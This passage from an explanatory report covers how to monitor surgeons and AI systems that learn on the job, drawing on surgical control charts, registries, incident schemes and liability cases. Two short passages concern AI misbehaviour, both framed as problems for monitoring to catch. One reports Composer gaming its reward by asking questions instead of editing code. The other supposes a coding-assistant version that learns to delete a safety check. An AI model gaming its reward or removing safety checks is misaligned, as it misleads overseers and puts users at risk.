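| Any major adverse event | 10.9% → 11.1% | 11.0% → 12.0% | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) |
| Death in hospital | 1.6% → 1.4% | 1.6% → 1.7% | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) |
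| Intensive care stay | 5.7% → 5.6% | 5.6% → 5.9% | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) |
| Reoperation | 4.2% → 4.5% | 4.4% → 5.0% | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| Severe complication | 3.9% → 4.3% | 4.1% → 4.7% | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.07) |

The charts prevented about one major adverse event for every 114 patients. Much of the difference between departments with and without charts arose because results got worse in those without them. Duclos and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 93 deaths, but the interval runs from 2 to 183.

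The median hospital had only three signals in two years, counting both good and bad, so the meetings and the changes to care probably did more than the signals. Duclos and colleagues accept that the extra attention to quality, rather than the charts, may have produced the benefit. The departments were also the first 40 to volunteer out of the 134 that qualified, and their staff knew which group they were in. The trial covered whole departments doing common operations, so it doesn't show how well charts protect the patients of surgeons who are still learning.

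### Monitoring an algorithm that learned during a trial

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, and its algorithm learns while the app is in use. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush well, and a sensor in the toothbrush measures their brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used the app for 70 days, between September 2023 and July 2024. The algorithm updated itself every Sunday using data from all the users.

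A badly timed message does little harm, but too many could lead people to ignore the app or leave the trial. Staff therefore checked every day whether anyone was getting too many messages or too few. The developers also prepared three fallback rules:

- If a phone couldn't get a new schedule of messages, it followed the last one it had saved. Each schedule covered 70 days, so the phone wouldn't run out.
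- If the algorithm couldn't produce a schedule, the system decided on each message with the equivalent of a coin toss.
- If data were missing or garbled, the system stored them but left them out of the next update.

The trial needed all three. For example, the algorithm's server went down for two days in November, affecting 23 users, and for two days in January, affecting 24.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh et al., 2024) sorts faults in these algorithms by severity. Red faults harm the participants' experience or the value of the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices, and green ones only need recording. The paper also reports on MiWaves, an app that learned daily how to help young adults use less cannabis. On the first day of its trial, staff removed some fraudulent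 participants without updating the algorithm's list, so it gave some people the treatments chosen for others. The developers fixed this within a day and rated it yellow, though the same fault could kill someone in a system that chose drug doses.

The automatic checks didn't catch everything. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that another part of the Oralytics software sent some users blank schedules, which clinic staff noticed on a dashboard. An engineering fault also made the data from 7 of the 79 users unusable.

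These checks covered the software and the number of messages but not whether people brushed better, so they would not have triggered an alert if the algorithm had learned to send messages at useless times. Trella and colleagues argue that nobody can fully validate this kind of algorithm until the trial is over.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times with users for whom a message made no difference in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before, the algorithm's estimate of a message's benefit rose well above the simulated estimates. In the morning, for similar people who had received more messages, the estimate also rose, but no more than in the simulations. On a chart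 of its estimates alone, the algorithm would have appeared to learn in both situations, though in the morning it probably had not.

Everyone in the trial used Oralytics, so the results can't show whether the app improved brushing overall. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a randomised trial of 230 people that is due to finish in September 2027.

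### Newer tests for changing models

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. "Anytime-valid" tests limit the chance of ever giving one. Suppose a monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2 after each failure and by 0.96/0.98 (about 0.98) after each success, and sounds an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 2%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains Ville's inequality, which gives this limit.

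The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so this is the earlier CUSUM with a threshold of 3, except that the total can fall below zero, which means a long run of successes delays a later alarm. After 200 successes, it would take 11 failures in a row to raise the alarm, compared with five for the CUSUM. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors models that predict whether borrowers will repay, draws on methods that restart the test to deal with changes that come late. Its test checks whether the borrowers who default are still the ones the model rated as risky, whatever the total number of defaults that month. A recession that raised everyone's risk in proportion would not set it off.

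*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes for cases that have the same features. Like adjusting for patients' risk, this should prevent a change in the mix of cases alone from raising an alarm.

Those methods can monitor a frozen system. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends an earlier test to classifiers that adjust to new inputs during use without being given the right answers. The test raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate of the changing model is higher than the highest plausible error rate of the original. Comparing with the original also guards against bio-creep. Another version of the test uses the model's own uncertainty instead of the right answers, but it could miss a model that becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate.

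These papers evaluate how well the tests detect changes, but none is a trial of whether people come to less harm when developers use the tests.

### When outcomes are late, altered or missing

No method of monitoring outcomes can detect harm before the outcomes appear. Suppose a surgical AI treats 1,000 patients a month and doubles the rate at which their cancers return, from 2% to 4%. If doctors could see each recurrence immediately, a CUSUM with a threshold of 3 would give an alarm after about nine days and six extra recurrences. If each recurrence took a year to appear, another 12,000 patients would have the operation before the alarm, leading to about 240 more extra recurrences.

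An early sign of trouble can shorten the wait, as de Leval's near misses would have, but only if it predicts the later harm. In the Dutch programme for transanal rectal surgery, the removed tissue was complete or nearly complete in every early patient, yet cancer still returned in some of them. When nobody knows which early sign to trust, it is safer to limit the number of patients until the first late outcomes are known.

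Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a sepsis alarm prompts early treatment, some of the predicted cases never occur. A monitor may then count those predictions as false alarms and report a fault in an alarm that was working well. The same effect can distort recalibration.

Switching the alarm off for a random group of patients would reveal its true accuracy but leave some of them untreated. A hospital could limit this test to borderline patients, for whom doctors are unsure whether to start treatment. Or it could track deaths from sepsis among all its patients instead of the alarm's accuracy. Oralytics avoids the problem because it decides partly at random whether to send each message about brushing, so researchers can compare people who got one with similar people who didn't. This is acceptable because neither sending nor withholding a message is dangerous.

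Other harms are never recorded. Suppose patients report only one in ten of the harms that an AI system causes. A true rate of 2% would then appear as 0.2%, and a true rate of 4% as 0.4%. A CUSUM adjusted to those rates would need about 2,900 cases to detect the doubling, instead of the 290 it would need if every harm were reported. If patients then got used to the system and reported fewer harms, the chart would show an improvement even if the true rate had not changed. A developer can check for unreported harms by asking a random sample of users what happened.

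Public complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applies anytime-valid tests to Reddit posts about ChatGPT as they appear. But posts cover only what users notice and choose to write about, and someone who received bad medical advice may not know it was bad.

A learner may also improve only the measure that people monitor. Composer's developers also tracked how often it edited code, which the reward didn't cover, and so caught its habit of asking questions instead. So at least one monitored measure should stay out of the reward. Someone independent should also examine a sample of whole cases, as Steiner and colleagues recommend after any alarm, because people can't tell from the total whether the cause was the surgeon, the rest of the team or a risk that the score left out.

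### Setting a target for a learner

If a hospital holds a beginner to an expert's 2% failure rate, the alarm will sound during ordinary learning, and staff may start to ignore it. But if the hospital allows a 6% rate indefinitely, a surgeon who never improves will pass.

A better target falls with experience along a curve that the hospital sets before the surgeon starts. Suppose the failure rate of earlier beginners fell in a straight line from 6% to 2% over 50 cases. The hospital can use the expected rate for each case as $p$ in Steiner and colleagues' weights. A success then subtracts 0.06 at the first case but 0.02 at the fiftieth, so the total will tend to rise if a surgeon's failure rate stays at 6%.

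One surgeon's first 50 cases are too few for monitoring to work reliably. A beginner who improves as expected would have two failures on average. One whose failure rate stays at 6% would average three, but would still have a 42% chance of two or fewer. Monitoring therefore can't replace a proctor during these cases, though it would work much better for an AI system that many hospitals share.

De Leval and colleagues also compared his results with a formula that allowed for the hospital's experience and each baby's anatomy. By patient 50, the formula predicted 3.5 deaths, and one baby had died. His total didn't catch up with the prediction until patient 59, when three babies in the run had already died, because his better-than-predicted early results offset the later deaths. Even when the expected death rate falls with experience, the running total of actual minus predicted deaths needs to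 be kept from going below zero, so that early success doesn't delay the detection of a later problem.

The hospital shouldn't adjust the curve to fit the surgeon's own results as they come in, or a slow decline will become the new standard. But it may have little other data to base the curve on. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues had no national average when they investigated deaths after heart transplants at one centre, so they used a rate of 15% instead (*Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*). For a new kind of AI system, there may be no earlier learners, in which case the first curve will be a guess.

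A normal learning curve also doesn't make the early harm acceptable. If an expert at the same hospital has a 2% failure rate, a patient has good reason to refuse a beginner with a 6% rate, even if that rate is typical for beginners. The hospital therefore needs a second limit that is based on the safest alternative available to the patient and is the same for beginners and experts. If a beginner can't stay within it even under supervision, the patient should go to someone else. A hospital might decide to exceed this limit to benefit later patients, as happened with the arterial switch. If so, it should decide in advance how many extra deaths would make it stop, and tell the families before they agree to the operation.

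## Registries and shared incident reports

A hospital that monitors only its own patients may treat too few to notice a rare harm. A registry pools the results of every case across many sites. Voluntary incident reporting also draws on many sites, but it covers only the cases that somebody chooses to report.

Suppose surgeons have used hip implant A in 3,000 patients and implant B in 200, and doctors report 30 failures of A and 10 of B. Implant B has the higher failure rate, 5% compared with 1%, even though A has more reported failures. A registry can give these rates because it also counts the implants that didn't fail. Incident reports usually lack the total number of cases, but they are still useful for describing a new kind of harm, often before anyone has thought to count it.

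### Heart valves and the number of procedures

In transcatheter aortic valve replacement, a doctor passes a new heart valve through a blood vessel, usually from the groin, instead of opening the chest. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to cover the procedure in 2012. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*, the conditions for coverage included minimum numbers of procedures and participation in a national, audited registry. Hospitals that didn't join the registry risked not being paid for the procedure.

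Vemulapalli, Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement*, used the registry to study 113,662 procedures at 555 hospitals from 2015 to 2017. For procedures through the groin, the 30-day death rate, adjusted for patients' risk, was 3.19% in the quarter of hospitals that did the fewest and 2.66% in the quarter that did the most.

The low-volume hospitals averaged 27 of these procedures a year. At that rate, the difference comes to about one extra death every seven years, which no hospital could tell from chance by looking only at its own results.

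New hospitals that were still learning might have caused the gap, so Vemulapalli and colleagues repeated the analysis without each hospital's first 12 months. The rates were then 3.10% and 2.61%, almost as far apart as before. This suggests that hospitals need regular practice as well as a careful start. It doesn't rule out a learning curve, though, because a hospital that does 27 procedures a year may still be learning in its second or third year. Good hospitals may also attract more patients, which would make high volume partly a result of good care.

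Deaths in hospital after the procedure fell from 4.5% in 2012 to 1.0% in 2018, according to *Influence of center surgical aortic valve volume on outcomes*. Experience probably helped, but over the same years the valves improved and doctors began to treat healthier patients. A registry therefore has to compare a hospital with others in the same period, because a poor hospital in 2018 would look excellent against the 2012 average.

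### The ASR hip

The ASR was a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thighbone, and the ASR XL replaced it. Both used the same metal cup in the pelvis. Australia approved them in 2004 and 2005.

Australia's joint replacement registry records each implant and any later operation to repair or replace it, known as a revision. According to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, the registry reported in 2006 that the resurfacing version had more revisions than usual, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference was significant by September 2007, and the registry told the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the Australian regulator.

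The TGA's expert advisers thought the revisions were probably happening because surgeons found the device hard to position. They treated the revisions as learning-period harm, which should have faded as surgeons improved. DePuy agreed to supply the device only to surgeons who took extra training. The Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014) records that the registry's October 2009 report still showed a worrying revision rate.

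The ASR XL took longer to identify. According to a timeline in the Australian Senate report, the registry's 2008 report found too many revisions only in hips that combined the cup with the Corail stem. A year later, the revision rate was too high with every stem. The TGA's advisers did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. For much of that time, the TGA was reviewing whether its process for investigating implants was fair, and it concluded that it was.

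DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009, 27 months after the registry's warning. It recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after British registry data showed that 12–13% of patients had needed a revision within five years.

Surgeons in Australia had implanted 5,573 ASR hips by the end of 2009, and about 93,000 people worldwide had received one by the time of the recall. Those totals include people treated before the first warning, but surgeons kept using the device after it. One witness told the Senate inquiry about receiving the resurfacing version in November 2008, 14 months after the registry had alerted the TGA. Another surgeon removed it two years later.

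The table gives the share of patients who needed a revision within five years, from *Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011).

| Type of operation | ASR | All other implants of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Total hip replacement | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |

If these rates held for all 5,573 hips, the ASR caused about 340 extra revisions in Australia within five years of surgery.

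Australia's health department defended the response, noting that use of the resurfacing version fell sharply and that the device left the Australian market well before any other. In additional comments to the Senate report, Senator Nick Xenophon replied that most of the fall came in 2007, before the company's training began. The registry found the problem early, but withdrawing the device took two years, and that delay harmed patients.

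### Norway's halt to a rectal operation

Norwegian surgeons began performing transanal total mesorectal excision in 2014. This is the rectal cancer operation after which cancer returned unexpectedly often in Dutch patients, despite proctoring. The first warning in Norway came from a hospital rather than a registry. Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner explain in *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision* that one hospital in each of Norway's four regions receives patients whose rectal cancer has returned. In April 2018, one of these hospitals, the Radium Hospital in Oslo, reported that cancers were returning early and in an unfamiliar pattern.

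A quick count found at least ten recurrences in about 110 patients. The national cancer registry then provided the recurrence rate after the standard operation over the same interval, which was 3.4%. Surgeons agreed in October 2018 to stop, and their national group formally recommended a halt that December.

*Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* (Wasmuth, Færden and colleagues, 2020) later reported the full audit of all 157 patients who had the operation. Cancer had returned in an estimated 11.6% of them by 2.4 years, compared with 2.4% of patients in the national registry. After adjustment for other differences, the risk was 6.7 times as high (95% interval 2.9 to 15.3).

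Three of the seven hospitals gave up after a combined total of five operations, so the other four averaged 38 each. At the national rate, each of those four would have had about one recurrence, but they averaged about three. A surgeon could easily have put the difference down to bad luck.

Norway could have found the problem sooner. *Maintaining patient safety with new surgical and invasive methods*, a report by the country's healthcare investigation board (NHIB), notes that the registry's form had no box for this technique, so the auditors had to collect the data from each hospital. In 2017, national guidelines had also recommended performing the operation only within clinical trials, but only one hospital told the board that it had started that way.

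The audit showed that Norwegian patients were doing badly, but it couldn't show whether the cause was the operation or the surgeons' inexperience. *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* followed 608 patients at eight high-volume Canadian hospitals and found that about 4% had a recurrence within three years, in line with other techniques. *Surgical Outcomes, Long-Term Recurrence Rate, and Resource Utilization* argues that the Norwegian and Dutch results came from surgeons early in their learning curves. Stopping was sensible on either explanation, but if inexperience was the problem, a country could restart the operation in a few high-volume hospitals.

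### What makes a registry work

A registry has to include nearly every case, because hospitals with poor results have the most reason to stay out. Australia's joint registry covers all surgeons and hospitals that replace joints. The US valve registry relied on Medicare's payment rule to get hospitals to participate. The revision proposed in June 2026 did not explicitly require hospitals to take part in a registry, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026).

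Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of clinicians and patient advocates, supported ending Medicare's evidence requirements for transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) in patients with symptoms because the evidence is now mature. SCAI (2026), a society of heart specialists, accepted that change but wanted registry participation to stay mandatory. It also asked Medicare to keep collecting evidence on newly approved valves and to consider doing so for hospitals new to the procedure. Medicare made its final decision by September, and medical societies responded by stressing that registries are essential (American College of Cardiology, *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026).

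The argument from mature evidence is reasonable for a procedure that has stopped changing, but it would be much weaker for an AI system that is still learning, because past results come from a version no longer in use.

The registry must also record exactly what each patient received. Norway's form recorded the type of surgery but not the route. Australia's recorded the cup and the stem separately, which made it possible to see that the ASR XL first stood out when paired with one stem. An AI system is also a combination of a model, its instructions, its settings and its stored notes, so recording only the product's name would hide a fault in one combination.

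Someone then has to compare the results with those of a suitable alternative and act on the findings. Australia's registry flagged an implant when its revision rate was at least twice that of other implants and the difference was statistically significant. A panel of surgeons then reviewed it, but the registry had no power to remove an implant from sale. The Canberra Times' *Thousands received dodgy hips* reported that surgeons had implanted 2,700 hips in one year from 24 brands that were failing at twice the normal rate. More than half of those hips were products the registry had identified at least two years earlier.

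### What exists for AI in 2026

AI has several incident-reporting schemes but nothing as complete as the joint registry. The nearest is for cars. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It loosened the rules from June 16, 2025:

- Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, where some reports were previously due within one day, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains.
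- Some crashes of automated vehicles with less than $1,000 of damage no longer need a report, according to Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025).
- If one company has reported a crash, others no longer have to report it too, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

The last change should make the data cleaner, because duplicate reports had inflated some totals. But anyone who compares crash numbers before and after June 2025 could mistake the effect of the rule change for an improvement in safety. The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. California's rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles could be calculated because companies testing there had to report their mileage.

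Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about some malfunctions. The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate rates, since many events go unreported and nobody knows how often each device was used. The system also works better for broken pumps than for software that gives wrong answers. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound, the doctor may record a late diagnosis without suspecting the alarm.

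In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This requirement will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

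Volunteers and researchers maintain the AI Incident Database, and anyone can submit a case to it. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. The number of entries in either could double because AI caused twice as much harm, because twice as many people used it, or because journalists took more interest.

| Scheme | What it collects | Must companies report? | Does it count total use? |
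|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Crashes above set thresholds | Yes | No |
| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Incidents from the public and the news | No | No |

None of these schemes was designed for systems that keep learning in use. The cars and medical devices they cover mostly stay fixed or are updated in batches, so a model name and a date usually narrow a fault down to one or two versions. They would not narrow it down that far for a system that changes every few hours.

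### A record for a system that keeps learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend broad indicators of how learning systems behave in use, similar to those used in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Because a learning system changes in use, unlike a medicine's formula, its record would have to show what the system was like when it acted.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
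|---|---|
| The system's state at the time: its version, settings and stored notes | Finding out which state did the harm |
| How many cases each state handled, including the uneventful ones | Calculating a rate |
| What the system had learned since its last test | Finding the lesson that caused the fault |
| The outcome, and whether anyone checked it | Telling "no harm" from "nobody looked" |
| Whether a person approved, corrected or overrode the decision | Counting errors that a person caught in time |

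Each record needs only a short code to identify the system's state, calculated from the system's files so that it changes whenever they do. The developer must also keep enough saved copies and training data to rebuild that state, because the code alone can't show how the system behaved.

The entry for what the system had learned should cover all recent lessons, even those that seem irrelevant. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that changing one tendency in a learning system can affect another that seems unrelated.

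### Tracing a fault across five-hour versions

Suppose a coding assistant gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer has done, for a total of 144 versions in 30 days. Each version makes 10,000 edits, one of which normally introduces a security flaw. Then version 61 learns to delete a safety check that users find slow, and the flaw rate triples. Further training happens to correct this in version 73.

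The 12 faulty versions introduce 36 flaws instead of 12. Programmers discover each flaw at some point in the following two months, so the 24 extra flaws add about 0.4 discoveries a day to the usual 4.8. Nobody would notice an increase that small. Anyone who did investigate would probably test the current version, which no longer has the fault, and find nothing wrong.

Recording the version behind each edit lets the company sort the flaws by when the assistant introduced them instead of when somebody found them. Even then, the company can't identify a faulty version from its flaw count alone, because a faulty version introduces three flaws on average and about 11 of the 132 normal versions would also have three or more by chance. The company has to look at runs of neighbouring versions, which share most of what they have learned.

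Versions 61 to 72 together have 36 flaws in 120,000 edits, where 12 would be normal. The chance of at least that many in a given run of 12 normal versions is about one in 60 million. Luck is a very poor explanation, even allowing for all the runs the company could have examined.

The company can then look up what version 61 learned, remove that feedback from future training, add a test for the missing check, and warn the right people. With the record, it has to recheck only 120,000 of that month's 1.44 million edits.

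This works because all users share one model. If the assistant learned separately for each customer, a harmful lesson might affect only a few hundred edits in each copy. Investigators would then have to group copies by what they had learned, so they would need the record of lessons more than the version number.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Australia's joint replacement registry seems to have paid for itself. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost from 1999 to mid-2022 at AU$42 million and its benefits at AU$434 million, mostly from avoided revision surgery. The benefits are less certain than the cost because the researchers had to estimate what would have happened in Australia without a registry, by comparing countries and periods with and without one.

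An AI system can easily log its own state and count its cases, but finding out what happened to people afterwards is harder. A developer could follow up a random sample to measure common harms, but a sample of 1,000 people would probably include no one affected by a harm that occurs in one in 10,000. For rare, serious harms, it would be better to link the system's log to existing records, such as those of hospital admissions and deaths. A system that recommends songs needs little of this follow-up because it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

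Linking records creates a privacy problem because the registry would connect a person's use of an AI system with their health. The record of what the system had learned could also be sensitive if it included users' own words. Hospitals could keep the detailed records themselves and share only totals for each version, as registries in several countries have done to compare hip implants. Totals can still identify people when a version has treated only a few patients, so the registry would have to combine small groups. Deleting old records also protects privacy, but some harms take years to appear, so a registry for a surgical system would have to keep at least the version and the outcome for that long.

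Companies may object that version histories and lists of lessons reveal how they train their systems. The US crash-reporting scheme partly addresses this. Companies are asked to report the version of the driving system, and have been able to ask NHTSA to keep that field out of the public data. The regulator can then trace a fault without competitors seeing the details. But outside researchers can't check the regulator's work, and in Australia the regulator was slow. A better compromise would be to keep the lessons confidential but publish each version's number of cases and rate of harm. Australia's joint registry already publishes results for named implants, and manufacturers still sell implants there.

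## Liability for harm done by a learner

A registry can show that a learner has injured people, but it doesn't pay for their care. The injured usually have to claim compensation from whoever harmed them, and an obvious defence for a learner is that everyone starts out inexperienced.

### Whether inexperience is an excuse

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal rejected inexperience as a defence for a learner driver. Mr Nettleship, an experienced driver, gave lessons to a friend's wife after checking her insurance. She drove into a lamp-post, and he broke a kneecap. The court held that she should have driven as well as a competent, experienced driver, although as a beginner she couldn't. According to a later judgment, *Hinkson v Holder*, she had to pay only half his damages because he had been sharing control of the car.

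The main argument for this rule is that a victim's protection shouldn't depend on the learner's skill. A pedestrian can't tell whether an approaching driver is a beginner, and an injury is just as bad either way. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) adds that a common standard lets people rely on strangers and saves courts from setting a separate standard for each defendant.

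From 1986, Australian courts required a learner driver to show a supervising passenger only the care expected of a beginner. The High Court of Australia abandoned this separate standard in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). An unlicensed 16-year-old, supervised by an older man, was driving on a gravel road when he steered around a piece of tyre, turned back sharply and accelerated. The car rolled over, and the supervisor was left tetraplegic. Four judges in the lower courts tried to separate the boy's inexperience from his carelessness and reached four different results. The High Court held that learners owe the same care as other drivers, even to passengers who know that the driver is a beginner. A supervisor who does the job badly can still lose part of the compensation, and the trial judge had cut this man's by 30%.

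The leading English case on junior doctors is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early in 1978. His doctors meant to put a tube into an artery to measure his oxygen, but they put it into a vein, which made the readings unreliable. A junior doctor and a more senior registrar both looked at the X-ray and missed the mistake. Martin received extra oxygen, went blind in one eye and lost most of the sight in the other.

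Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal held that a hospital doctor must show the skill that the post requires, regardless of experience. Lord Justice Glidewell added that inexperienced doctors can be expected to ask senior colleagues for advice. *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions* explains that a junior who does so has very probably met the standard. Martin's junior doctor had asked the registrar to check, and the court based the hospital's liability on the registrar's mistake.

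The same hospital was sued again in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). A junior doctor examined a one-year-old girl with meningitis at about 5 a.m. but did not find out that her parents had called for help because her eyes had been rolling. The trial judge thought a consultant would have found this out but a junior doctor did not have to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that any doctor in that job should ask why parents have brought a child in before dawn. One appeal judge added that a registrar who performs an operation must be as competent at it as a consultant.

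American courts have also raised the standard they apply to doctors in training. *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, a case report with a legal commentary, explains that courts held residents to a lower standard from the 1950s to the 1980s. They now generally hold first-year doctors to the standard of a general practitioner, and later residents to that of a specialist in their field.

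### Blame without fault

It seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they couldn't do, and a junior doctor doesn't choose to be the only one on duty at five in the morning. Lord Justice Jackson accepted in *FB* that the rule is harsh on defendants, and called the legal standard "an imperfect compromise".

Learners rarely pay compensation themselves. A learner driver's insurer usually pays, as does the hospital that put a junior doctor on the night shift. *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017), on the UK Human Rights Blog, argues that if the health service gives doctors work above their level, it can reasonably be expected to pay for the injuries. Because the hospital also decides who works at night and who supervises, making it pay puts the cost on an organisation that can reduce the risk.

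Insurance makes the rule bearable but is a weak reason for having it. In *Imbree*, Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out that the same question arises in many activities where insurance isn't compulsory, and that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the defendant is insured. He also accepted that the law would be intolerably harsh on drivers without insurance. Damages in the case exceeded 9.5 million Australian dollars, far more than a teenager could pay.

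The other reply is that learners can ask for help. A junior doctor who isn't sure about an X-ray can show it to someone senior. This works only when learners realise they need help, and the doctor in *FB* didn't. She believed that parents always mention something as frightening as rolling eyes without being asked.

The unfairness largely disappears when the learner is a machine, because nobody's reputation suffers for mistakes they couldn't avoid. A similar unfairness can arise for the developer, who may have been careful and still released a system that makes a beginner's mistakes. Courts normally ask whether the developer took reasonable care, not whether the system did. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed judging a computer that replaces a person by its actions, as courts judge people. A robot that drove like a beginner would then fail the test,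 as Mrs Weston did, however carefully its makers had built it.

Even a strict standard doesn't guarantee compensation. In *Wilsher* in 1988, the House of Lords left the finding of negligence in place but cancelled the award of £116,199. Too much oxygen was only one possible cause of Martin's blindness. Researchers had also linked this kind of blindness to other conditions common in premature babies, and he had suffered from several of them. He was nearly ten when the judges ordered a new trial on the cause. Someone injured by a learning system could also struggle to prove what caused the harm, especially if the version responsible no longer exists.

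### Telling people that they are dealing with a learner

A patient who knows that a surgeon is inexperienced can go to someone else. In 1990, Donna Johnson, who was being treated in Wisconsin, needed an operation on an aneurysm (a swollen artery) at the back of her brain. She asked her surgeon, Richard Kokemoor, how often he had done it. According to her evidence, he answered "dozens" and "lots of times". He had operated on that kind of aneurysm twice, and never on a large one like hers. The operation left her unable to walk and with impaired speech and vision.

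Johnson dropped her claim that he had operated carelessly and sued because he hadn't told her enough to make an informed choice. The trial in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* produced very different estimates of the risk of death or serious disability:

| Source of the estimate | Risk |
|---|---|
| Kokemoor, before the operation | 2% |
| Kokemoor's expert witnesses | 5–10% |
| One of the world's best surgeons for this operation | 10.7% |
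| Articles that Kokemoor had read beforehand | About 15% |
| Johnson's experts, for a surgeon with his experience | 20–30%, probably near 30% |

If Johnson's experts were right, an inexperienced surgeon would kill or seriously disable about 19 more patients in every hundred than the best surgeon. Surgeons with more experience worked at the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away.

The jury found that a reasonable patient would have refused the operation if fully informed. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin (1996) ruled that the jury had rightly heard about Kokemoor's inexperience, the comparative risks and the option of going elsewhere. The judges kept the ruling narrow, saying that doctors don't always have to give patients comparative statistics and that the question of referral wouldn't arise for most simpler operations. It mattered in this case that the operation was exceptionally difficult and that Kokemoor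 himself had described its risks in numbers.

Johnson only had to show that proper information would have changed a reasonable patient's decision, not that a better surgeon would have avoided the injury. This makes disclosure a powerful basis for a claim, because even the best surgeon would have harmed about one in nine such patients.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed. The National Law Review lists Maryland with Wisconsin among the states where a surgeon's experience can matter to informed consent, while other states don't require surgeons to volunteer it. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), a Washington surgeon had practised keyhole gallbladder removal on pigs and performed it on two patients before he damaged a third patient's bile duct. An appeals court decided that he hadn't needed to disclose his inexperience. Pennsylvania's highest court went further in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), holding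 that a surgeon's experience was irrelevant to informed consent even when the patient had asked about it. The state legislature responded in 2002 by letting patients sue doctors who knowingly misrepresent their experience.

The courts that refused to require disclosure worried that surgeons who had to reveal their inexperience might also have to reveal a bad night's sleep or a recent divorce, a concern also raised in Kokemoor. A learning curve is a better candidate for disclosure than either, because a hospital can often measure it and the patient can often avoid it.

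A company could tell the users of a live learner that the system is still learning, how often it has recently caused harm, and whether a frozen version is available. If a walking aid has led to 3 falls in every 10,000 uses while learning and the frozen version has led to 1, some users will accept the extra risk and others won't. Without a frozen version to choose, the warning would mostly make people anxious. The company would also need to update the figures regularly, because the system changes as it learns.

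Bystanders can't choose whether to encounter a system that is still learning. Nobody asked Elaine Herzberg whether she accepted the risk from an experimental car. Even a user who knows that a system is learning hasn't necessarily agreed to go without compensation. Mr Nettleship knew he was sitting beside a learner driver, but the court treated his question about insurance as proof that he had not agreed to bear the risk. Disclosure can therefore help people avoid a learning system, but it is a poor reason to deny them compensation if they are injured.

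### A robot maker's duty to warn hospitals

Warning the hospital can also benefit patients. On September 9, 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci surgical robot, made by Intuitive Surgical. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate operations but only two with the robot, both with a proctor, and Taylor's was his first robotic operation without one.

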